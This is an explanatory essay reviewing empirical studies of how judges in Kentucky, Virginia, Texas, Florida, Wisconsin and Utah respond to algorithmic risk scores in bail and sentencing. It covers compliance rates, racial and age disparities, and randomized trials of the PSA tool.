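A statewide racial gap can grow even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose judges in two counties require no money bail from 30 percent of defendants in each racial group. After a reform, the rate rises to 50 percent for both groups in the first county and stays at 30 percent in the second. If 90 percent of the state's white defendants and half of its Black defendants are in the first county, the statewide rate becomes 48 percent for white defendants and 40 percent for Black defendants, an eight-point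 gap that did not exist before the reform.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges in counties with a larger share of white residents responded more to the new recommendations, but that this was only part of the explanation. Even the same judge was more likely to override the lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one.

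Stevenson's interpretation of this, quoted in Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, is that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Kentucky's judges decided by phone, but their forms listed race at the time, and a defendant's name and county could also suggest it.

The moderate category, however, covered eight different point totals, and a judge who heard "moderate" on the phone also heard details of the alleged incident. If those details were more serious for Black defendants in ways the court data did not record, some of the difference between defendants who looked similar in the data would reflect their cases rather than their race. The comparison is still much more informative than a statewide gap because it holds the judge and the risk level constant.

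Albright's result is about the bail that judges first set, and Stevenson's is about who stayed in jail. Both can be right, because a defendant who has to pay bail may still get out.

The two sources of the gap need different remedies. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, attributes the disparities to risk assessment tools and suggests educating judges and perhaps overhauling the algorithm. But a better algorithm would not make a reluctant county follow the recommendations or stop a judge from interpreting the same label in two ways.

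### The effect of the recommendation alone

HB 463 changed several things at once, so Stevenson's results apply to the law as a whole. In a later paper, Albright tries to isolate the effect of the recommendation, using about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 18, 2011, and June 30, 2013, when the scoring formula did not change. The sample excludes offenses for which the law directed police to stop making arrests. Albright also reconstructs each defendant's exact total score, which the judges never heard.

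The paper first uses a method called difference-in-differences to estimate the law's effect on lenient decisions, meaning those that set no money bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after June 2011, so the change in their bail decisions indicates how decisions for other defendants would have changed without the law. For example, if lenient decisions had risen by 18 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants and by three points for high-risk defendants, the method would attribute 15 points to the law.

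The actual estimate was also about 15 percentage points. Judges had previously made lenient decisions in 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases, so the increase was about 50 percent. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The rate barely changed for high-risk defendants, so judges probably had not become more lenient in general.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the law changed judges' decisions. Without the law, judges would have required money or detention for 69 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, contrary to the new recommendation. Assuming the law made no decisions harsher, it changed about 15 of those 69 decisions, or 22 percent. Judges still required money or detention in the other 54 cases.

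But the 15 points may reflect new information as well as the recommendation, because some judges may not have asked about the risk level until the law required it. Albright deals with this in two ways.

#### Defendants on either side of the line

Defendants who score 13 are similar to those who score 14, but after June 2011 only those who scored 13 received a lenient recommendation. Albright estimates that lenient decisions in that period were 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it.

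The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because two other things also changed at the line. Officers described defendants just below the line as moderate risk and those just above it as high risk, and defendants above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method called difference-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

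The before-and-after comparison works fully only if judges were using the risk levels before recommendations were introduced. Albright checks this at the line between low and moderate risk. The law made the same recommendation on both sides, so a difference in judges' decisions there should reflect only the label.

| Gap in lenient decisions (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
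|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At the lower line, the gap before the law was 80 percent as large as the gap afterward. Albright infers that judges had been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. This makes it possible to correct the estimate at the upper line. If *R* is the effect of the recommendation, *L* the effect of the label and *F* the effect of the extra felony convictions, then:

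- After the law: *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7
- Before the law: 0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *R* + 0.2*L* = 6.2. If the label had no effect, *R* is 6.2. If the label accounts for the entire gap before the law, *L* is about 8.1 and *R* is 4.6. The recommendation therefore raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since 16 percent of defendants just above the line received lenient bail, this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

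The range looks more precise than it is because it accounts for uncertainty about the label's effect but not for chance variation in the four gaps. The two gaps from before the law are based on less than three months of decisions. The correction also assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both lines, and that judges who had ignored the levels would respond to them like other judges.

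#### Defendants who were plainly low risk

Albright's other approach is to study people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. They had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, so the judge learned almost nothing new from hearing that they were low risk. If recommendations only provide information, the law should have had little effect on these decisions.

Lenient decisions nevertheless rose by about 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of 66 percent. This is the more persuasive of the two tests because it does not depend on a chain of estimates. Judges had also been setting money bail, or something harsher, for about a third of the people who received the tool's lowest possible risk rating.

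The percentages for the different groups are easy to confuse:

| Group | Lenient decisions without the recommendation | Estimated increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases, whole effect of the law | 31% | About 15 points | About 50% |
| Cases near the moderate–high line, recommendation only | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanors with no risk factors | 66% | About 15 points | 22% |

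Albright concludes that the recommendation accounts for most of the original 50 percent effect. But the 50 percent and 30–40 percent estimates describe different defendants, so they can't be subtracted from each other. At the moderate–high line, the correction lowers the estimate only from about 40 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. Together with the result for plainly low-risk defendants, this makes it hard to explain the law's effect mainly by judges learning more about risk.

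### Blame, obedience and effort

Albright's preferred explanation, as told to McKay, is that the legislature that made the recommendation may take some of the criticism when a judge follows it.

But Albright tests this theory against only one alternative, that recommendations work by providing information. The data count against that alternative but don't rule out any other reason a judge might have for following a recommendation.

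One possible explanation is that judges were obeying the law. The statute uses the word "shall", and lawyers were ready to enforce it. In an overview for Kentucky's public defenders, Preston (2011) called for "aggressive bail appeals" and wrote that most courts that did not change their practices would be violating the new laws or bending them. A judge might have become more lenient out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid being reversed on appeal, without worrying about newspaper coverage.

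Obedience alone can't explain why the median judge still refused the recommended release in nearly two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk cases. But it could explain the increase if some judges felt bound by the law and others used their power to decide that a defendant was risky after all. The wide variation among judges fits both this account and the blame account, since some judges have more reason than others to fear criticism.

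Judges may also have set money bail less often because it took more effort. A judge who wanted it for a low-risk defendant now had to give a reason. Even if that took only a few words on the phone, having to justify one option and not the other might have changed some close calls in a decision that takes minutes. Written reasons are a less likely explanation, because the law required them only in limited circumstances and lenient decisions rose at every low and moderate score. If paperwork mattered much, the increase should have been largest for the drug charges that carried the special documentation rule, but Albright does not report results for those charges separately.

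The pattern across risk scores offers a little evidence about whether judges respond to blame, or to obedience or effort. Suppose a defendant's misconduct does 100 units of harm to the judge, or 70 if the blame is shared. Sharing the blame then reduces the judge's expected harm by 12 units for a defendant with a 40 percent chance of misconduct, but by only 1.5 for one with a 5 percent chance. The duty to obey a statute, or the nuisance of giving a reason, is about the same in both cases. One might therefore expect blame to matter most for riskier defendants, and obedience or effort to matter equally for riskier and safer ones.

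In Kentucky, the increase was 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0 and 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. This slightly favors obedience or effort over blame as the explanation. But the number of decisions that change also depends on how many judges were close to switching at each score, which is unknown. Even a little protection from blame could sway a judge who had narrowly chosen money bail.

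Elections might allow a better test. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges give harsher sentences as their own reelection approaches. If Kentucky's recommendations worked by sharing blame, they should have had the most effect near elections, when judges felt most exposed to blame. If judges were obeying the law or avoiding a minor inconvenience, the timing of elections should have made little difference.

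Albright describes a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that judges gave different sentences when the sentencing guideline recommendation was miscalculated, whether it was too high or too low. The error adds no information about the defendant, but judges may follow the recommendation out of respect for the guidelines or to protect themselves from criticism, so this study can't separate those motives either.

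All three accounts could explain why Kentucky's reform faded. Judges may have found that the legislature gave them little protection when a released defendant caused trouble. They may have learned that appeals were less common than they had feared, or they may have become used to saying "flight risk". Albright's data end in mid-2013, when Kentucky replaced its tool with the PSA, so they show that recommendations changed decisions over about two years but not how long the effect lasted.

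### More lenient bail without much less detention

Albright's 15-point increase is based on the first bail decision, while Stevenson and Doleac's four-point increase is based on whether the person left jail before trial. If a judge drops a money requirement that the defendant would have paid, only Albright's measure changes.

Many defendants who avoided money bail because of the recommendation would have been released anyway. Before the law, 63 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released, although judges set no money bail for only about 31 percent. These figures come from slightly different sets of cases, but they suggest that nearly half of the defendants with money bail still got out. If a defendant had not posted bail within 24 hours, the pretrial officer told the court, and the judge could change the terms. So some of the defendants who avoided money bail would otherwise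 have been released a day or two later.

Suppose the law spares 15 of every 100 defendants money bail. If seven of them would have paid it and been released anyway, only eight more people leave jail. The observed increase was four, so either more of the 15 would have paid or judges must have become stricter with other defendants. The first explanation is plausible, because judges may have been most willing to drop money bail for people whose bail was already low. A gain this small would then be erased as judges' response to the law faded.

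Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in a program that took the release decision away from judges for low-risk people charged with certain minor offenses and automatically released them on their own recognizance. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the program raised the rate of release on own recognizance by 50 percentage points and reduced the use of money bail by about 20 points. Eligible defendants spent 42 percent fewer hours in jail before trial. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points.

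Money bail had not been keeping everyone in jail, even among the defendants who no longer had to pay it. Of this group, 47 percent were released within a day when they otherwise would not have been. The rest either would have been released that quickly anyway or still were not.

The fall in money bail under automatic release was only somewhat larger than the initial effect of the 2011 recommendations, though the two policies covered different defendants. Automatic release also helped reduce detention by letting defendants out sooner, without the wait for a judge, and by preventing judges from returning to old habits in the cases it covered.

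Kentucky still uses both approaches. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* describes a protocol that lets staff release some low- to moderate-risk people without contacting a judge. Judges decide the remaining cases, and the current Kentucky Revised Statutes still direct them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Yet years after the law took effect, the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60 percent of the state's cases involved money bail.

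## Sentencing in Virginia and adoption studies elsewhere

Bail decisions in Kentucky depended mainly on what a defendant might do before trial. At sentencing, a judge must also decide what punishment the person deserves, and so has more reasons to depart from a risk tool. Virginia was the first state to include such a tool in its sentencing guidelines, and its records show in some detail when judges follow the recommendations and for which defendants.

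### A recommendation to spare lower-risk offenders

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the legislature set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A new sentencing commission built a tool to identify those with the lowest risk. After a pilot, the state introduced the tool statewide on July 1, 2002.

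The Virginia tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and, until a later revision, employment and marital status. In the original version, being under 30 added 13 points, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added only nine.

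If the total is below a cutoff, the officer checks a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front of the judge's worksheets. For someone facing prison, the alternative can be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. For someone facing jail, it is probation or another sentence without incarceration. If the total is above the cutoff, the box stays empty and the ordinary guideline range applies. A judge who ignores a checked box doesn't have to explain why, because a sentence in the ordinary range also complies with the guidelines.

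Judges share these decisions with prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and in many of those cases the two sides agree on a sentence that the judge only has to approve. "Judges" here is therefore partly shorthand for judges and prosecutors together.

### Different people in prison, but not fewer

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the tool's influence by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff, who had similar scores but different recommendations. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Sentences also changed for people far from the cutoff, rising by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and falling by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest.

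Judges still overrode most of the recommendations. They gave an alternative sentence in only 44 percent of the cases where the tool recommended one.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the total effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002, much as Albright did in Kentucky. Neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence changed detectably. Since the tool could only recommend leniency, and low-scoring defendants did receive more of it, judges must have become harsher with the others. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges also responded when the box recommending leniency was left unchecked.

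Suppose judges give alternatives to 30 of every 100 eligible defendants before the tool arrives, and the tool then recommends an alternative for 50 of them. At Virginia's 44 percent rate, 22 of those 50 get one. At Virginia's 16 percent rate for defendants without a recommendation, so do eight of the other 50. The total is still 30, but it includes some defendants who would not have received an alternative before.

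A second tool, which Virginia adopted for sex offenders in 2001, also had an unintended effect. It could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range, by 50, 100 or 300 percent as scores rose. Yet after its adoption, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Defendants just above the first cutoff got longer sentences than those just below it, so the overall fall must have come from judges being more lenient toward people with low scores.

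Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable with a lenient sentence because they could cite the score as a second opinion. This is close to Albright's account of shared blame. The idea that judges learned something new from the score explains the result less well, since the worksheet ranked offenders without giving any probability that they would reoffend.

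If Virginia was now locking up riskier people in place of safer ones, crime should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable evidence that it did. In their main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, and most of their other measures showed no clear change.

Virginia's legislators would have gotten more of what they wanted if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) simulates that scenario. The incarceration rate among eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if everyone with a checked box had avoided jail and prison, and by about 7 points if those facing prison had served a year in jail instead.

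### Leniency toward the young

Age explains much of the overriding. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative sentence than older defendants with the same score and guideline recommendation, whether or not the tool recommended an alternative. According to the appendix, the younger defendants' sentences were about 23 percent shorter than those the same judge gave older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

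The tool still made things worse for young people, but by much less than it would have if judges had always followed it:

| Change in the chance of incarceration | Actual effect of adoption | Simulated effect with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants under 23, relative to older defendants | +4 points | +15 points |
| Black defendants, relative to white defendants | No detectable change | +3.7 points |

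Full compliance would also have lengthened young defendants' sentences by roughly 50 percent relative to those of older defendants. Judges' actual use of the tool lengthened them by about 12 percent.

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and less mature, and many of them stop offending as they grow up. Every state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several have special provisions for young adults. A judge who spares a high-scoring 20-year-old may be following this practice, even though the decision looks like a mistake when measured only by prediction. Virginia's tool used age only as a predictor, so being young raised a defendant's score and counted toward prison, even when the judge saw it as making the defendant less blameworthy.

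Under the threshold rule, a judge can accept the tool's estimate of risk and still detain fewer young people because the judge considers incarcerating them a greater harm. The judge overrides the tool to serve an aim it leaves out, so a more accurate prediction would not remove the disagreement.

Stevenson and Doleac found other signs that judges were showing mercy rather than predicting risk better or worse than the tool. Judges gave alternatives more often to women and unemployed people than to others with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac also built their own risk score from a wider set of records and checked whether it predicted when judges would depart from the official one. It did not, so they found no sign that judges were correcting the tool's predictions. However, the new score also came from written records, so it could not reflect anything a judge learned in the courtroom.

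Sentencing records do not show judges' motives either, and some judges may underestimate how often young people reoffend. Leniency may also lead to more crime. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were incarcerated more often, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it. The estimates for defendants under 23 were similar in size but too imprecise to be conclusive. If they are right, judges who spare young people from prison have accepted, on the public's behalf, some crimes that prison would have prevented.

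This matters for studies that predict large benefits from replacing judges with algorithms, because they often treat releasing a high-risk person as an error. Rambachan and Ludwig, for instance, assume in their test of New York's judges that unrecorded facts matter only because they help predict whether someone will return to court. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges' reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too. If it does, such studies exaggerate how badly judges predict. The argument is weaker for bail than for sentencing, though, because people who have not been convicted should not be detained as punishment, so young people's reduced blame is less relevant.

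### Racial gaps in the score and in its use

White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline-recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores.

Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities after Virginia adopted the tool, though they could not rule out a 12 percent relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. One reason is that judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly, so a tool that recommends alternatives less often for them may change little. The result was different for age because judges had been much more lenient toward young people than the tool's recommendations were.

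The results were less reassuring among the judges who relied most on the tool. Stevenson and Doleac measured how sharply each judge's decisions changed at the cutoff and studied the more responsive half. Among those judges, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' after adoption. Their relative chance of incarceration also rose by about 4 percentage points, though this estimate is less certain. Responsive judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that greater reliance on the tool would widen the gap elsewhere.

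Judges' discretion to override the tool protected young defendants, but it also worked against Black defendants. Among defendants not recommended for leniency, white defendants were about 3 percentage points more likely to get an alternative sentence than Black defendants with similar scores. The appendix shows that Black defendants' sentences were about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same judge, score and recommended sentence. The good reasons for overriding the tool for young defendants do not justify the overrides that disadvantaged Black defendants.

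Full compliance would not necessarily have solved this. In the main simulation, it widened the racial gap in incarceration by 3.7 points. The increase was smaller and statistically insignificant when Stevenson and Doleac assumed that low-risk defendants facing prison would get six or twelve months in jail rather than no incarceration. The simulations used the same scores but different rules for turning them into sentences, which changed how much a defendant lost by missing the low-risk category.

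Another study covers more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Judges using the tool gave markedly less jail time to low-risk offenders but appeared to discriminate against Black offenders, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). The reduction for low-risk offenders is compatible with an unchanged incarceration rate, because judges could have treated other offenders more harshly.

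### Why the same tool mattered more in some courtrooms

Virginia's judges used the same worksheet in very different ways. In fiscal year 2016, they gave alternative sentences to 42 percent of the defendants rated low risk, but individual judges' rates ranged from 7 to 85 percent. Nearly half of all the alternative sentences that year included some jail time.

A survey sent to all 161 of the state's circuit court judges in the winter of 2017–18 helps explain the variation. Of the 85 who replied, eight in ten thought sentences for drug and property crimes should account for the risk of reoffending. But only about half always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38 percent relied primarily on their own experience. One judge who paid the worksheets little attention likened using them to visiting a psychic.

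Seven in ten judges also said that their area had too few alternatives, such as outpatient drug or mental health treatment, and three quarters said that having more would change how they sentenced. One judge reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. Sentencing data partly support these complaints, because judges imposed more alternatives without jail in areas with more treatment available. Those areas may differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that new clinics alone would change sentences. But a judge who agrees with the tool may still override it because the county lacks the money for alternatives.

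The survey also included a question about requiring judges to give written reasons when they refused a low-risk defendant an alternative. Six in ten expected the rule to increase the use of alternatives, but two thirds opposed it, and several complained about the extra work. This fits the possibility that effort influenced Kentucky's judges, though survey answers show only what judges expect they would do.

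Any influence Virginia's tool had did not last. Stevenson and Doleac found that the difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and usually indistinguishable from zero after that. The share of low-risk defendants who received alternatives also gradually fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent later.

Training and novelty may have drawn attention to the tool at first, or judges may have tried it and found it unhelpful. Virginia's tool scored only 0.58 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model that used more information, including race, and it reached just 0.59. People convicted of similar nonviolent offenses are hard to distinguish by risk, so an experienced judge had little reason to defer to the score.

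### A two-month effect in Texas

Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, gave defendants no research-based risk scores until it adopted a pretrial tool on January 14, 2013. From that day, pretrial officers scored more than three quarters of the people booked into jail, based on their age, past missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug use. Officers often used the score to make a recommendation, which they passed to the judge if they favored release.

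Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked shortly before and after the change. The county had not announced the exact date, so defendants could hardly have timed their arrests around it, and the two groups looked alike in most respects. Stevenson and Doleac made a similar comparison, but their cutoff was a score instead of a date.

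In the published version, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) report that release without having to pay rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. These are relative changes, so if 40 of every 100 defendants had previously been detained, an 8.5 percent fall would free between three and four of them. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there were hints of a rise in nonviolent crime.

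In Texas, the increase in release and the fall in detention lasted two months at most. Kentucky's gains and the tool's influence in Virginia also faded, but much more slowly. A court that evaluated its new tool after six weeks could easily conclude that a temporary effect was permanent.

Travis County introduced scores and recommendations together, so the study can't separate their effects as Albright's did in Kentucky.

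### Less confinement and a wider racial gap in Broward County

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues studied sentencing in Broward County, Florida, before and after the arrival of COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. They used more than 10,000 court records and a model of how facts about a case lead to a sentence of confinement. The defendants in one of the laboratory experiments described earlier also came from Broward County.

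After COMPAS was adopted, people it rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people it rated high risk were much more likely to be confined. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the racial gap in confinement widened.

A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose judges originally confine 50 percent of Black defendants and 45 percent of white defendants. With the tool, they confine 20 percent of people rated low risk and 60 percent of those rated high risk, whatever their race. If the tool rates 40 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants low risk, judges will confine 44 percent of Black defendants and 36 percent of white defendants. Both rates have fallen, but the gap has grown from five to eight percentage points, even though judges now treat people with the same rating alike.

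Bahl and colleagues describe their results as potential associations. Prosecutors' policies or the mix of cases could also have changed between the two periods, and the conclusion depends on how well the model accounts for these changes. Still, sentences moved toward the scores in both Broward County and Virginia. The overall incarceration rate fell only in Broward County, so knowing that judges pay attention to a score is of little help in predicting whether a court will lock up fewer people.

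### New Jersey, Lucas County and the problem of simultaneous reforms

Megan Stevenson notes in The Hill (*In US bail reform, justice-by-algorithm can only go so far*) that pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after the state adopted risk assessment but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county did the same. She credits the tool with contributing to New Jersey's decline but argues that the effects of these tools depend on how people use them.

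New Jersey also nearly eliminated money bail in the same overhaul, which could have greatly reduced the jail population by itself. Suppose a state has 1,000 people in jail awaiting trial, 400 of them only because they can't pay bail. It abolishes money bail and adopts a risk tool on the same day, and the jail population falls to 600. The tool may have had no effect, because ending money bail would have freed all 400 anyway. Or it may have kept 200 of them out of jail, because judges who could no longer set unaffordable bail would have ordered them detained if they hadn't seen their low scores. The jail population would be 600 in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the tool had an effect.

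Adding other places that changed their bail laws at the same time would not separate the two effects. Comparing New Jersey with Lucas County doesn't separate them either, because their laws, judges and jails differed in many ways. The rise in detention in Lucas County is only a before-and-after change, so something other than the tool may have caused it. It still shows that adopting a tool doesn't guarantee a fall in detention.

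In *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release*, Viljoen and colleagues (2019) reviewed 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower when a tool was used (pooled odds ratio 0.63). If 40 percent of people would otherwise have been incarcerated, the rate would fall to about 30 percent. Pooling the studies makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove any errors the studies share.

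That would be a large effect, but more than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias. Places often adopt a tool because they already want to lock up fewer people, and they may also be changing their laws, training their judges and paying for more supervision. Comparing incarceration before and after adoption attributes the effects of all these changes to the tool. Virginia's results deserve more weight than a typical before-and-after study because Stevenson and Doleac had a comparison group, and the sentencing commission's detailed records showed almost no other relevant policy changes at the time.

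Random assignment deals more directly with the problem of simultaneous reforms. If the same judges, under the same law, receive the report in some randomly chosen cases but not in others, a reform affects both groups and can't explain a difference between them. Courts in Wisconsin and Utah have tried random assignment, with largely null results.

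## Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In both trials, judges received the PSA report in about half of their cases, selected at random, and decided the rest without it. Any difference between the two sets of decisions too large to be chance was caused by the tool.

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran both trials. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County, Wisconsin, trial as the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions, though trials in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

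The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, court staff printed the PSA report for the prosecutor, the defense lawyer and the commissioner. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked printing. The commissioner, who makes the first bail decision, chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, and cash bail. During the trial, the county also stopped requiring drug tests of every defendant and began sending automatic text reminders to those under supervision, but these changes applied to both even- and odd-numbered cases.

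### What an agreement rate of 75 percent means

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions with recommendations in 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. The software calculated a recommendation in every case, even when nobody in the courtroom saw it.

| Dane County | Without the tool (943 cases) | With the tool (948 cases) |
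|---|---|---|
| Tool and commissioner both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner gave a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The commissioner's decisions matched almost 70 percent of the tool's recommendations when the commissioner had not seen them, and about three in four when the commissioner had. Showing the recommendations therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. An ordinary court has only the right-hand column, so it could mistake all of the agreement for the tool's influence.

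The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the commissioner gave way to the tool. The commissioner's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the tool and 24.5 percent with it, so the commissioner gave way in about one in five of the cases where the two would have disagreed. That is close to the 22 percent implied by Kentucky's records and the 23 percent in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment. The estimate assumes that the tool never moved a decision away from its own recommendation. If it sometimes did, it changed more decisions than the net difference between the two rates.

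A comparison of release rates would not have shown this influence, because exactly 705 people in each group received signature bonds. The mix of people who received them differed, however. The share receiving a signature bond rose from 85 to 89 percent among people for whom the tool recommended one, and fell from 57 to 48 percent among those for whom it recommended cash bail.

The full trial showed the same pattern. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the tool was available, people with higher scores received cash bail more often and people with lower scores received it less often. At a new-arrest score of 5, signature bonds fell from 58 to 45 percent. Most of the drop was offset by cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19 to 30 percent, while larger bail barely changed.

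The tool may also have affected men and women differently. In Imai and colleagues' first-year counts, signature bonds rose from 79 to 84 percent for women and fell from 74 to 72 percent for men. Only about 400 of the defendants were women, so chance could easily produce this difference. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in decisions.

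*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the Dane County trial, found that the tool cut the variance of bail amounts, a measure of how widely they spread, by about half. This may not mean that the tool made bail much more consistent, because variance is extremely sensitive to rare, very large values, and the amounts ranged from zero to $1 million. Two extra bails of $1 million in the group without the tool would be enough to produce the whole difference.

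### How the commissioner used the report

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the missed-court score and recent missed court dates, then at whether the person had another case pending, and finally at the new-arrest score. He paid less attention to the recommendation, which he suspected came from a hurried debate about community standards. If this is accurate, the tool influenced him mainly through its scores and its summary of the person's record. The trial can't confirm this because the scores, record and recommendation were all on the same printout.

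The printout could also influence him through the lawyers. He often encouraged them to refer to it or explain why they disagreed with it, though they usually received it only minutes before the hearings began. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving the printout to both him and the lawyers, which may differ from the effect of giving it to a judge alone.

The tool had much more influence on how closely the county supervised people after release. Commissioners decided whether to refer someone to pretrial services but rarely, if ever, specified one of the four levels of supervision. When they didn't, staff automatically applied the level on the PSA report, or used their own judgment if the case had no report. The tool's advice on supervision therefore worked much like a binding rule, because it took effect without anyone deciding to follow it.

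### The same influence in a much stricter court

In the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues randomly assigned people rather than cases, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Their data cover 9,855 first arrests. The judges worked from electronic files, without a hearing. "Release" in the table means release on the defendant's own recognizance.

| Utah | Without the tool | With the tool |
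|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose release | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Both chose against release | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Tool recommended release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Tool recommended against release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| **Agreement** | **42.3%** | **48.3%** |

In Utah, agreement rose by 6 percentage points when judges saw the tool's recommendation, almost the same as in Dane County. By chance, the tool recommended release slightly less often in the group whose judges saw it. Adjusting for this lowers the increase to about 5 points, and a similar adjustment lowers Dane County's slightly. The tool therefore changed about the same share of decisions in both places, although judges agreed with it 76 percent of the time in Dane County and 48 percent in Utah. An auditor who knew only those two rates would probably conclude that the tool mattered far more in Dane County.

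The direction of the influence differed, however. In Dane County, the tool made decisions more lenient for some people and harsher for others. In Utah, it moved decisions almost entirely toward release. Judges' decisions there matched 20 percent of release recommendations when they didn't see them and 28 percent when they did, while they matched about 85 percent of recommendations against release in both cases. The overall release rate rose from 18 to 24 percent.

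Utah's judges set cash bail for 72 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing, even when they had the tool's report. The commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, did so for only 11 percent, and rejected nearly half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail. The tool was therefore harsher than the commissioner but more lenient than Utah's judges.

The two places had set up the tool fairly similarly, so its setup does not explain this. In the groups whose judges did not see the tool, it recommended against release without payment in about 36 percent of cases in Dane County and 34 percent in Utah. In the same groups, Dane County's commissioner set cash bail in 25 percent of cases, while Utah's judges did so in 82 percent. The defendants may have differed too, since Dane County often issued citations instead of making arrests and let many people charged with misdemeanors pay a standard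 amount before any hearing. A procedural difference could also matter a great deal, because a defense lawyer spoke for nearly every defendant in Dane County, while nobody spoke for defendants in Utah.

### Changed decisions and unchanged outcomes

Griffin and colleagues found no statistically significant change in pretrial misconduct, time in jail or racial disparities, which Dane County had hoped the tool would reduce. Among people whose cases included the report, 28 percent had a new arrest or citation, compared with 27 percent of the others. Missed court dates, new violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness were also similar in both groups.

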